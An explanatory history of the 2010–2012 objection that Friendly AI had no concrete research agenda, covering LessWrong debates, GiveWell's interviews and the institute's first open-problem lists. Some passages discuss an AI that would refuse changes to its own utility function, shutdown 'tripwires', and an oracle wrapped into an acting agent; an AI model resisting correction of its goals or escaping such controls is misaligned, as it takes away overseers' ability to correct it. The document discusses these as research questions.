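# The criticism that Friendly AI had no concrete research agenda, and the open-problem lists of 2012 and 2013

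## Friendly AI and the Singularity Institute before 2010

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman artificial intelligence whose designers have made sure that its goals and actions are good for humanity. Yudkowsky, an American writer and self-taught AI theorist, worked on the idea at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he founded in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Around 2010 critics objected that "Friendly AI" named a goal but no problem that anyone could start working on. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director in October 2013 (MIRI, 2014), answered with lists of open problems and then technical reports, which led to the institute's technical agenda of December 2014. It remains open how far the lists turned the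 goal into research problems and whether those were the right problems.

By his later account, Yudkowsky first wanted to build any AI at all, as fast as possible. The chance that an AI might turn out badly seemed minor to him at the time, but he looked into it because he felt he owed it to the project's funders, above all Brian Atkins. This risk soon became the centre of his work, and from 2005 the whole institute concentrated on the risks of general AI.

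### What "Friendly" meant in 2001 and 2004

The first long statement of Friendly AI was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which used the term for "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky thought such a system might quickly go far past the human level, so he set two restrictions on its design. The design may not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a safeguard might work for a while but would fail in the long run. Designers should also assume that nobody can constrain the AI by force.

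The definition concerns outward behaviour and does not specify a mechanism. Yudkowsky illustrated it with an imaginary planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer traffic accidents and disagree only about which side produces fewer. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would therefore need only the underlying aim, and would find out which side was safer without a programmer telling it "right" or "left". He added that a perfect Friendly AI does the friendly thing even if one programmer has misunderstood what that is, and a "truly perfect" one does it even if all of them have.

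Yudkowsky admitted that he had not yet said what counts as friendly. He summarized it as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity," but meant that summary for human readers, not for an AI. He also discussed a sceptic's example in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an open conjecture in mathematics, and the AI turns the whole solar system into computing hardware to do it. Everyone who hears the story immediately knows that this is unfriendly, which Yudkowsky attributed to complicated machinery in the listener's mind. An AI that fully understood that machinery might not need any compromise in its design. Nearly 150 of the work's about 280 pages describe the goal system intended to make an AI friendly, under headings such as "Layered Mistake Detection" and "Wisdom Tournaments".

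Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated the part of the theory that describes "the objective or thing-we're-trying-to-do". Yudkowsky joked that the text would be out of date by late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added a note that this had taken two days.

The proposal, CEV for short, rests on a difference between what a person decides and what the person wants. LessWrong, the discussion site where Yudkowsky published much of his writing, illustrates this in its wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A respects his decision without helping him. To help Fred, you have to ask what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Under CEV, an AI would do this for everyone at once. It would predict what people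 would choose if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own idea of a good person, and would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole. By LessWrong's definition, it would then look for the desires that converge.

On a mailing list in 2004, Yudkowsky described what success would look like for the proposal, which he called "collective volition" there. If the AI worked correctly, it would be transparent, meaning that switching it on would in effect put an approximation of humanity's extrapolated will into action. That will might decide to change the AI's code, or to write something other than a Friendly AI.

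### Utility functions, Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The later problem lists take for granted a small stock of ideas from decision theory and the theory of prediction.

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent with one tries to maximise the expected value of that number. Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Staying dry with free hands is worth 10 to her, staying dry with an umbrella 8, and getting soaked 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Carrying it gives 8 in any weather, so she carries it. She need not have these numbers in her head. In the same mailing-list post, Yudkowsky pointed out that the original mathematics starts with decisions and derives wants from them, by showing that some utility function summarises any set of decisions that obeys certain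 axioms of consistency.

Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, and Solomonoff induction is an idealised way to get them. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then predicts what comes next by taking the weighted average of these programs' predictions. For the sequence 0101010101, suppose that one program prints "01" forever and is 10 bits long, and that another prints "01" five times and then only ones, and is 20 bits long because it has to store the point of change. Both fit the data perfectly, but the first has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. If these were the only two candidates, the chance that the next digit is 0 would be 1,024 in 1,025, or about 99.9%. No real computer can run the full method, because it would have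 to know what every possible program eventually prints, and no general procedure can determine even whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, adds action to this prediction method. Its programs represent possible environments that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards. AIXI keeps the programs that match its history, weights them by length as before, and picks the action that begins the plan with the highest expected total reward over its remaining time. For example, a machine might have two buttons that each give between 0 and 10 points a press. The left button has given 5 points three times. The agent has never tried the right button, but its weighted programs predict an average of 4 points from it. With one press remaining, AIXI chooses the left button. With a hundred remaining, it may well try the right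 button once, because discovering that it gives 10 points would gain far more than the point or so the trial is likely to lose. AIXI is exactly defined but, like the prediction method it uses, uncomputable.

In January 2010 Yudkowsky recorded video answers to questions from Less Wrong readers. One reader asked whether his theory of Friendly AI would be like AIXI, impossible to run but useful for guiding intuition, or whether he meant to produce plans for an actual machine. He said he wanted to produce the plans, but thought one probably had to construct theories that nobody could run first, because they show what one is trying to do. He thought the right path went from a precise, impractical AI to a precise, practical one, and that starting with something imprecise and tidying it up later would not work.

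### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

The best-known theoretical work that Yudkowsky had made public by then concerns a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very good predictor sets out two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. After the predictor has made its forecast and left, you choose whether to take only the opaque box or both.

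If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing you do now can change that. In either case, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. Causal decision theory, the standard view among many philosophers, counts only what an act causes, so it recommends taking both.

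Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends taking one box. An agent that follows it treats its choice as the output of a calculation, and asks which output would be best given that any accurate model of the agent runs the same calculation. The predictor had such a model, so if the agent's calculation outputs "one box", the model's did too, and the million is there.

The puzzle has practical consequences for an AI that can edit its own code. Suppose the AI follows causal decision theory and learns about the boxes a day before the predictor makes its forecast. By the standards of that theory, its best option is to rewrite itself into an agent that will take one box, which means abandoning causal decision theory. Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory that an agent would keep after thinking it over. He also wanted a reflective decision theory, which would say how an agent should decide about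 changes to its own decision procedure. Timeless decision theory was a step towards this, but he did not claim that it was a complete reflective decision theory.

### Arguments about risk, and a page of research areas

Much of the writing from the institute's circle argued that the danger was real, rather than discussing design. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, which they called "foom". James Miller and Carl Shulman wrote guest posts. Yudkowsky also argued for the danger in a later conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He complained that people who first hear of the problem tend either to propose a simple design that supposedly suffices or to deny that AI needs constraints. He thought the problem was solvable, though not simply,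 and that a wise strategy would have the AI learn human values in detail and build on them.

The Singularity Institute also had a public page of research topics, *Research Areas* (2011). A blogger copied it in April 2011, but the institute may have written it much earlier, since the latest dated work on the page is from 2006. The page divides the first phase of a research programme into eight areas containing 23 projects. Most of them mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

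Several of the theoretical projects reappear in the later lists. One is reflective decision theory. The institute wrote that statistical decision theory has little to offer on software that regularly makes radical changes to its own source code. Another project is to find the conditions under which an AGI's goals stay the same while it modifies itself. Giving the system a top-level goal of keeping its goals is "clearly not enough to guarantee invariance", and nobody had seriously investigated what else it would take. The institute also wanted a mathematical version of CEV, which was still an informal proposal, and the conditions under which a group's CEV exists, given that its members' beliefs may diverge. It also called for a formal notion of ethical behaviour, without which nobody can prove theorems about an AI's ethics, and mentioned that the AI researcher Shane Legg had tried and failed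 in 2006 to prove limits on how far anyone could guarantee such behaviour.

The institute also proposed to adapt Lojban, a constructed language based on predicate logic, for talking to early AGIs, and to translate Mizar, a library of formal mathematics, into a format that theorem-proving programs could use. It expected the Mizar job to take one qualified person six months. Other proposed projects were a provably correct operating system, tests of intelligence and ethics inside a simulated 3D world called AGISim, and programming languages that were fast enough for AGI and allowed programmers to prove a program correct. Later items included a shared vocabulary for comparing AGI designs and better methods of probabilistic reasoning. The design of an AGI itself, "arguably the most critical component", was mostly for the second phase.

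### Yudkowsky on the size of the problem, 2010–2011

In his January 2010 answers, he divided the work into finding out what the problem is, understanding it and solving it, and placed himself partway through the second step. He and Marcello Herreshoff, his main collaborator, had spent the summer of 2009 on something they suspected would be a difficulty. They produced a precise, formal account of what they wanted to do and why the obvious approach failed, along with one workaround that lacked some of the properties of a real solution. He did not say what the difficulty was. He said that most of the real progress consisted of things he would rather not talk about, and that timeless decision theory was the main exception.

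He thought the work should be precise and done by a small group. In his view, an AI could go through a billion self-modifications in a row and become much smarter than its makers without disaster only if it were built to a very high standard of precision. He said that saving the human species comes down, metaphorically, to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement". He wanted the group to be small partly for secrecy, because if the understanding spread widely enough, someone would use it to throw together a simpler AI that destroys the world. He thought society spent ludicrously little on the problem, but that billions of dollars would mostly buy noise, because few people can work well on a question when they don't find out quickly whether they were wrong. When asked who had made interesting progress outside the institute's own supervision, he named only Wei Dai. He declined to predict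 when dangerous AI would arrive, but said he was not acting as though humanity could safely take until 2050.

In a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would first finish a book on human rationality, then take at least a year to study mathematics. After that he meant to "plunge into the decision theory of self-modifying decision systems and never look back", finish the theory, implement it and run the AI.

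Yudkowsky's argument to Baez for starting there began with Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. In the same way, an AI that maximises expected utility and can rewrite itself should refuse changes to its utility function, since those changes would lead to worse outcomes by its current utility function. Yudkowsky could not turn this into a proof. The existing formalisms go into infinite loops when an agent considers modifying the part of itself that does the modifying, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle to a system certifying its own reasoning as sound. With a solution, he said, one could build a self-improving AI and know that it would keep its original utility function. He did not expect the mathematics to be deep, and guessed that about 95% of the difficulty would lie in working out which theorem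 was true and worth proving.

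## The objection that nobody could start work on Friendly AI, 2010–2011

The fullest statement of the objection was "Friendly AI Research and Taskification", which the user multifoliaterose posted on LessWrong on 14 December 2010. The author agreed that a Friendly AI would be enormously valuable, but doubted that research on it was a cost-effective way to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. As far as the author could tell, nobody had divided the problem into tasks finely enough for systematic progress. The author called such a division a "taskification", asked whether anyone had even a conjectural one, and was willing to change position if so.

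### The argument from taskification

The argument starts from a distinction that another LessWrong user, Alicorn, had drawn between tasks and problems. Making a peanut butter sandwich is a task if you have the ingredients, the tools and the knowledge. If you have no bread, it is a problem, and treating it like a task will only slow you down. Becoming immortal is also a problem, since nobody can just do it.

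We know that making a sandwich can be divided into steps because many people have made one, but we have no such evidence for a problem that nobody has solved. Such a problem may be mathematically undecidable, a law of physics may rule out a solution, or a solution may exist that humans cannot reach. Multifoliaterose concluded that a problem can be solved only if it can in principle be divided into tasks, though this alone doesn't guarantee success.

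That premise is hard to dispute, but it is too weak to support the objection. It concerns what is possible in principle, while the complaint was that nobody had produced a taskification by December 2010. Most research problems start out undivided, and dividing them is often a large part of the work. Multifoliaterose more or less granted this in the comments, explaining that the doubt was about researching Friendly AI without a taskification, not about researching what a taskification might look like. On this reading, the post asks researchers to look for a taskification first.

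The author also warned against drawing too much comfort from history. People have landed on the Moon and worked out the chemical composition of distant stars, which once seemed out of reach. But people remember more successes than failures because successes are more interesting. Many mathematical problems remain unsolved. For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. People have wondered since the ancient Greeks whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers, and the best mathematicians still can't answer the question. The author thought that successful researchers owed as much to choosing their problems wisely as to ambition.

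Multifoliaterose questioned whether Friendly AI was a battle worth choosing, and compared it with building an AGI of any kind, for which there was at least a conceivable path. Richard Hollerith, another LessWrong user, had described Monte Carlo AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable agent, by sampling possible futures instead of considering all of them. Some people thought a human-level version would need prohibitive computing power and memory. Multifoliaterose could imagine ingenious tricks that would reduce the requirements, but admitted to being very ill-informed about this. Hollerith added in the comments that he had mentioned the program only to show that AIXI could be promising despite being uncomputable, not as evidence for the value of Friendly AI research.

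The author saw no such path for friendliness. Yudkowsky's idea of a Friendly AI seemed hardly more developed, relative to the size of the task, than the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea of surrounding a star with structures that capture its energy. Somebody would have to turn an intuitive understanding of friendliness into computer code. Even making an AGI recognise humans as special seemed impossible to start on, because a programmer would first need to know how the AGI worked, and nobody did. Given a design, the code for recognising humans would still look intractable, and somebody would then have to make the AGI friendly towards them. One commenter wasn't sure that humans were the right category, and thought the AGI might need to recognise sentient beings in general.

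The comparison is a little unfair, since AGI also depended on tricks that nobody had found. But a programmer can at least ask how close a real program comes to AIXI. The nearest equivalent for friendliness, CEV, was too informal to measure a program against.

Multifoliaterose thought that a more promising way to reduce existential risk was whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain in enough detail that a computer running the copy thinks as the original person would. Multifoliaterose had in mind emulating a trusted, highly intelligent person who cared about human well-being, and quoted Carl Shulman's suggestion that emulations could help to create a single power able to control the pace of AI development everywhere. That power could then take billions of subjective years to design a safe AI. Multifoliaterose did not break emulation down into concrete tasks either, so the preference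 rests on an impression that the path is clearer.

One commenter thought emulation would come too late to matter. The commenter argued that engineers seldom copy nature exactly, as they didn't build aeroplanes by scanning birds, and that if anyone got a scanned fruit-fly brain to work, someone else would scale it up 10,000 times and hack it into something useful. Multifoliaterose replied that even if emulation was unlikely to arrive first, it could still offer a better chance of a good outcome than Friendly AI research.

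### The replies on LessWrong

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on decision theory in the site's discussions, thought he could see a way forward. Researchers would first study what information specifies a decision problem and how an agent solving the problem holds that information. They would then learn how to extract it from particular agents, such as humans, and so define the "human decision problem". Finally, they could look for an efficient algorithm to solve that problem and the best way to collect the human data.

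Multifoliaterose accepted that people could work on decision theory but doubted that the later stages were feasible unless they were also broken down into detailed tasks. Multifoliaterose argued that decision theory might lead to Friendly AI, but so might any basic research. For example, solid-state physics could produce technologies that meet people's needs cheaply, which could calm political unrest. That could make armies more careful with AI and so allow more time for a better idea. And if someone did divide Nesov's programme into tractable tasks, academics might solve them without any special effort from the institute.

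The physics comparison is unfair to Nesov, because his second stage would use the results of the first, whereas the author's chain from physics to AI safety depends on a series of political accidents. The doubt about the second stage is more serious, because people often violate the consistency axioms behind utility functions, and Nesov's outline doesn't cover how to begin with such an agent.

Mitchell Porter found it "very easy to outline a recipe" for Friendly AI:

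1. Use cognitive neuroscience to work out human values and how humans think about the nature of morality.
2. Automate that kind of thinking and apply it to the values, which gives a moral ideal relative to humans.
3. Design an open-ended AGI and give it this ideal as its goal.

Porter thought this defined a research programme full of concrete tasks, some of them very difficult, and said he had some idea where to begin on each. Another commenter objected that most people have confused beliefs about the nature of morality, so an AI should not base its goals on them. Porter explained that he meant the innate machinery behind such thinking, not people's opinions. CEV has to extrapolate human values by some method, and he wanted to take that method from the human brain too. But there may be several ways to extract a method, so one also needs a way to choose among them, and so on. Porter considered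 finding where this regress stops to be one of the programme's tasks.

Multifoliaterose encouraged Porter to write up the concrete tasks. The request was reasonable because each item in the recipe describes a result without explaining how to get it. For example, "Design an open-ended AGI architecture" restates the whole problem of AGI. Porter also said the extrapolation required a reflective decision theory, which did not exist yet.

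Yudkowsky replied that a reflective decision theory was at the top of his basic theoretical to-do list. Multifoliaterose thought this sounded like general AI research, and added that a research programme is only as strong as its weakest link. A commenter pointed out that the choice of problem made little sense for someone who only wanted to build a machine intelligence, because existing decision theory was already good enough to automate 99% of jobs if anyone knew how to implement it. Proofs about self-improving systems would matter to someone who worried about what goals those systems would end up with.

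The commenter had a point, but keeping an AI's goals stable would preserve bad goals as well as good ones, so the complaint about the weakest link still stands. Another commenter preferred to treat an AI as something that performs a single action, which seemed to remove the stability problem. Yudkowsky answered that this meant sweeping the issue under the carpet and hoping that the AI would deal with it. If the single action is to build another AI, for instance, the same question arises about that AI's goals. Of all those who replied, Yudkowsky named the most specific piece of work. But he had not published the formal account that he and Herreshoff had produced in 2009, so outsiders couldn't tell how ready the problem was to be worked on.

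A user called WrongBot compared Friendly AI with nuclear physics to argue that a project that looks intractable may not stay that way. WrongBot wrote that nobody knew in 1939 whether an atom could be split, and that six years later atomic weapons had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. The date is a poor choice, because Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin in December 1938. Within months, physicists in Paris and New York found that splitting uranium releases more neutrons, which might split more atoms. By the spring of 1939, physicists had something to measure and an obvious next experiment.

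The comparison works better for 1933, and multifoliaterose partly conceded it after looking up the history. That year the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the hope of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine", and Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr were also sceptical. multifoliaterose changed their mind about how much weight to give experts on a technology's prospects, and could imagine Friendly AI suddenly looking tractable too. But without a compelling research agenda, its chance of success still seemed vanishingly small to multifoliaterose, who agreed on this point with the user XiXiDu. XiXiDu had parodied the institute's research programme with a plan for colonising space that included inventing the technology to terraform planets.

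WrongBot also argued that an extra dollar would do more for Friendly AI than for emulation, because research that could lead to emulation already received 1,000 to 10,000 times as much money. WrongBot guessed that the world spent $1–2 million a year on Friendly AI, which would put spending on the precursors of emulation between $1 billion and $20 billion. That is plausible only if one counts nearly all neuroanatomy, as WrongBot did. But extra money helps a neglected field only if there is something useful to spend it on. Another commenter remarked that if the chance of success didn't matter, praying to Zeus would look even better than Friendly AI.

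Will Newsome, speaking for some of the institute's Visiting Fellows and not for the institute, said a group was already drawing up a roadmap. The group had listed hundreds of problems, along with relevant fields, but preferred not to publish the lists yet. The user cousin_it was exasperated that they were hiding hundreds of subproblems from people who might solve them. Newsome disputed this description, saying the group did not know which problems mattered or whether it had phrased them correctly. He called the lists "quarter-done brainstorming sessions" and said the group might have open problems for LessWrong or the mathematics site MathOverflow in a few months. A former fellow remembered pushing for such work and mostly being told that everyone should leave thinking about friendliness to Yudkowsky.

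This news encouraged Multifoliaterose. The lists are evidence that people near the institute saw the same gap, but as Newsome described them, the lists did not fill it.

### GiveWell's conversations in 2011

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, raised a similar doubt when it considered whether donors should support the institute. In its June 2010 blog post *Singularity Summit*, co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. A reader commented that just defining the right questions about Friendly AI would be a huge leap forward. In August Karnofsky added that many arguments for working on existential risk would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people involved. He had more trust in projects that were expected to have some tangible effect in the short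 or medium term, because they could then be tested against reality.

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows programme, and others at the institute. According to Karnofsky's notes, the institute spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000–700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Staff said one of their main theoretical questions was how to build something that repeatedly modifies its own source code but keeps the same overall goal. They were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, which might one day cost several million dollars a year, and had no immediate plans for more funding.

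The lack of plans fits multifoliaterose's objection quite well, since a group with a list of well-defined problems could presumably have hired people to work on them. Karnofsky's own criticism was mostly about the team. He saw few achievements he found impressive, such as patents, commercially viable inventions or publications outside philosophy. He didn't think the mission strictly required these, but he thought people with rare insight into AGI should be able to produce some along the way, perhaps in speech recognition or translation. The staff were trying to publish in academic journals but were wary of releasing anything that might help others build an AGI. They also explained that the institute had often changed direction. For example, Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language called Flare until he decided it was the wrong problem.

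Patents would have been some evidence of the staff's ability, but a good speech recogniser is weak evidence that its makers can keep an AI's goals stable. Karnofsky had little other evidence to use, though. If nobody outside the institute can tell what would count as progress on the main question, an evaluator has to judge the people by their other work.

On 10 May Karnofsky spoke by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. They began by discussing whether the institute had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said he knew little about its research output, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He wanted to see tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour departed from what its makers expected.

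Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use, or even before computers existed. Tallinn answered that he put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, so the situation was more like having a terminal disease or defusing a bomb. He argued that even if it was too early to build the tools, doing nothing would be much worse.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He thought the whole framework of friendly and unfriendly AI was "sufficiently vague" that it most likely wouldn't apply to what actually happened. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different, and the actions people associated with defusing it might set it off. This objection goes further than the complaint about missing tasks, because even well-defined tasks could address the wrong problem.

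Tallinn and Karnofsky kept emailing until 24 June, mostly about which kind of AGI people would build. Karnofsky imagined one that worked like Google Maps. The user describes a goal, and the program turns the description into a utility function. It predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data and reports the action with the highest utility. The user can then examine the predicted consequences or add constraints. The program would not act in the world, just as Google Maps doesn't drive your car, and it would not rewrite its own code. A greedy or malicious user could do terrible harm with it, but such a user would ignore research on friendliness anyway.

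Tallinn worried about the part that makes the predictions, which would have to go beyond anything people or computers could do at the time. He also thought it would be easy to turn the program into an agent by adding a short "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries it out. The query might, for example, be which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. He added that developers would be tempted to ask the system for improvements to its own code. Karnofsky replied that they would be unlikely to let it rewrite itself freely if this was unsafe, since it could already do most of what they wanted.

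Tallinn argued that Karnofsky's scenario would make the institute's work irrelevant only if three conditions all held. The first AGI would have to be of the Google Maps kind, it would have to be free of harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to create an AGI of another kind. Even if each condition had an 80% chance given the ones before it, all three would hold only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). Tallinn gave the scenario less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1% after considering further evidence. Karnofsky did not fully accept this summary of his position. He thought specialised AI would most likely overtake the institute's work before anyone built an AGI. For instance, he thought a program that was superhuman only at philosophy could quickly redo everything the institute had done.

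They did not resolve this. Tallinn's point about conjunctions is a fair argument against being nearly certain that the research was useless, but it doesn't show that the research was useful. Showing that would take a separate argument that people were likely to build an AI that rewrites itself, and that theory from 2011 would still help when they did.

### The question about rigour, November 2011

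Hours after becoming executive director in November 2011, Muehlhauser invited LessWrong users to send him questions. A user called quartz asked what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor", claiming that essentially no academics believed it was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently said in a talk that Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of AGI, so AI researchers ought to be able to appreciate good work on it. But the institute's publications, including the one on timeless decision theory, were mostly high-level arguments.

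Muehlhauser asked whether quartz meant the kind of rigour that journals such as *Risk Analysis* or *Minds and Machines* require. Quartz meant mathematics precise enough for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, or the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*, with results clear and modular enough for other researchers to use. Quartz wanted to own a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI 15 years later, in 2026.

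James Miller, an economist at Smith College, answered that he believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Shulman, who worked there, reported that the philosopher David Chalmers considered the institute's decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that it had not done more to explain the theory to academics. Shulman conceded that the institute had no PhDs on its staff and that most of the technical work had fallen to Yudkowsky, who had spent several years on blogging and his book. Wei Dai remarked that the blogging was partly meant to attract researchers but had not brought the institute a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. Shulman knew of talented people who were interested, but said there hadn't been "much of a core FAI team and research program" for them to join.

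Muehlhauser answered the question, among others, in a video he posted on 10 December under his user name, lukeprog. In his introduction, he recalled that one of his first projects as an intern had been the institute's first strategic plan, on which he spent over a hundred hours working with everyone there. His written replies in the November discussion also focused on making the institute easier to understand from outside. He was publishing monthly progress reports, planned an annual report, and had just co-written *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which put many of the institute's main arguments into academic form. These steps were useful but did not supply the mathematics that quartz had asked for. Muehlhauser thought decision theory had attracted people because it offered results that most of the field could agree on. Another participant thought the results so far were too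 tenuous for that, and that they were mainly useful for clarifying what remained to be done.

Wei Dai had a different worry about mathematical rigour. Researchers might prove a design safe and then discover that the proof was wrong or that their formal definition of safety had missed something. This happens often in cryptography, even after decades of research on how to define and prove security. He expected friendliness to be harder than security to define and test.

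### Four tests for a research problem

None of these critics set out criteria for a good research problem. The four tests below are this report's own, derived from their criticisms.

1. The problem has a precise statement. Amodei found the basic concepts vague, quartz asked for mathematics, and Newsome's group did not know whether it had phrased its problems correctly.
2. Someone with suitable training can take a first step now. This was multifoliaterose's main demand.
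3. People can recognise a solution when they have one. Karnofsky wanted results that reality could check, and quartz wanted results that other researchers could use.
4. Someone has argued that a solution would help to make an AI friendly. Multifoliaterose's example of solid-state physics, the emails about Google Maps and Wei Dai's warning about definitions all concern this link.

A problem can pass some of these tests and fail others. Whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers is a precise question, number theorists have plenty to try, and a proof would settle it, but it has no known bearing on Friendly AI. The institute's project to translate the Mizar library also does well on the first three tests, but its link to friendliness is weak. A formal definition of ethical behaviour has a much clearer link, but in 2011 nobody could say how to begin or how to tell whether a proposed definition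 was right. Yudkowsky had argued publicly that reflective decision theory mattered, but outsiders still lacked a written statement of the problem that they could work from.

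## The first lists of open problems, October 2011 to January 2012

In October 2011 Yudkowsky gave a talk called "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence" at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Muehlhauser posted the list of problems on LessWrong and later, with Yudkowsky's permission, the slides. LessWrong users discussed five of the items:

- Extend Solomonoff induction to higher-order logic and to anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists and can observe anything at all.
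- Find a theory of logical uncertainty for agents with limited time to think.
- Derive a utility function from a detailed, psychologically realistic model of how a human makes decisions.
- Find a better formal account of how causal and mathematical inference combine.
- Make hypercomputation conceivable to an AI. Hypercomputation means computing things that no ordinary computer can, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

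Newcomb's problem shows why the item about causal and mathematical inference is needed. The forecast causally determines whether the million is in the box, but it matches your choice for a mathematical reason, since both come from the same calculation. An agent that follows timeless decision theory has to track both kinds of connection.

Hypercomputation is on the list because every hypothesis in Solomonoff induction is a computer program. Suppose the universe contained a box that always answered correctly whether a given program would stop. No program can produce all of the box's answers, so the true hypothesis would not be among those the method considers. One LessWrong user objected that Solomonoff induction already uses a universal computer and that nothing is "higher" than that. The user was right about what a computer can print, but a mathematical theory can describe a box whose answers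 no computer could work out. Still, nobody has found such a box, so it is hard to see why the problem was urgent.

Another user saw value in dividing a problem into parts, but thought Yudkowsky was presenting one problem as if it were three. The user argued that intelligent agents just maximise some measure of utility, and that an agent that does this well will deal with anthropic questions and logical uncertainty along the way. The same user thought other items belonged to existing fields. Economists already use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from their choices, and causal inference looked to the user like ordinary induction about systems that change in a lawful way.

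The problem with the first complaint is that an agent needs probabilities to maximise expected utility, and both of those items are about how to get them. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person in a closed room, and on tails it creates ten people in ten identical rooms. You wake up in one of these rooms. Some philosophers think the probability of heads is 1/2, since somebody would have woken up either way. Others count the people you might be, one on heads and ten on tails, and get 1/11. Now someone offers you a ticket for $2 that pays $10 if the coin landed heads. The ticket is worth $5 on the first view and about $0.91 on the second. The instruction to maximise expected utility doesn't determine which probability to use.

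Logical uncertainty causes a similar difficulty. If you have one second to bet on whether the billionth decimal digit of π is a 7, a probability of one in ten seems sensible. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so standard probability theory gives the statement a probability of either 0 or 1. As the commenter suggested, a complete theory of how to maximise utility with limited time would cover this case, but nobody had that theory, and classifying the problem as part of it doesn't provide a way to solve it.

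The same user also commented on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. The user wrote that an ordinary utility maximiser playing against its own clone would cooperate because it would expect the clone to make the same choice. That is true of an agent that judges each choice by what is likely given that choice, but causal decision theory recommends betrayal because the choice does not affect the clone. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, and the user took one side of it by calling the cooperating agent "ordinary".

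### Muehlhauser's draft and the January list

Muehlhauser had started naming open problems a month before the Summit. In an interview that MIRI (2011) published on 15 September, two weeks after the institute hired him as a researcher, he said there were dozens of open problems in Friendly AI theory that people could make progress on right away, without the huge computing resources that whole-brain emulation would need. He asked ten questions about what an AI should value, such as where the brain stores values and whether the values of all humans would converge. He then asked five about the AI itself, including how an agent can make optimal decisions if it can edit the source code of its own decision mechanism.

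In his December video, Muehlhauser answered a question about what the institute would give someone as capable as Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, to work on. He repeated the five questions from the interview and said the institute would like to write them up in full technical detail but lacked the researchers and the money. In the discussion of the video, the user bryjnar asked where the progress was if the institute was so focused on solving important problems, and XiXiDu wished there was "a list of known problems that need to be solved". Muehlhauser replied that progress was hard partly because nobody had summarised even the basics clearly.

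He posted a draft of such a list that month, using notes by Yudkowsky, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The finished version, *So You Want to Save the World*, followed in January 2012. Both versions divide the problems into three groups. The first, safe architectures, covers how to build an AI that people can confine or that can take on a safe set of goals. The second, safe goals, covers what those goals should be. The third, strategy, ranges from technological forecasting to fundraising. The draft has 11 entries on architectures, 8 on goals and 11 on strategy, and the January version has 10, 7 and 12.

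Most entries in the draft are a line or two long. For the January version, Muehlhauser gave nearly all of them a paragraph and references to the literature, so that a newcomer could at least see what others had tried. The draft has an entry on whether anthropic reasoning needs a solution or is "perhaps a confused issue resulting from underspecified problems". That is a fair question about the ticket example above, because people in the ten rooms might buy different numbers of tickets depending on whether they care about each other's winnings. In January he moved anthropic reasoning into an entry on how an AI should choose its prior, the probabilities it starts with before seeing any evidence. He removed the question of whether Friendly AI and CEV are coherent ideas from the list but kept it in the introduction. He also split an entry on human values in two and added one on which problems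 humans could leave to an AI.

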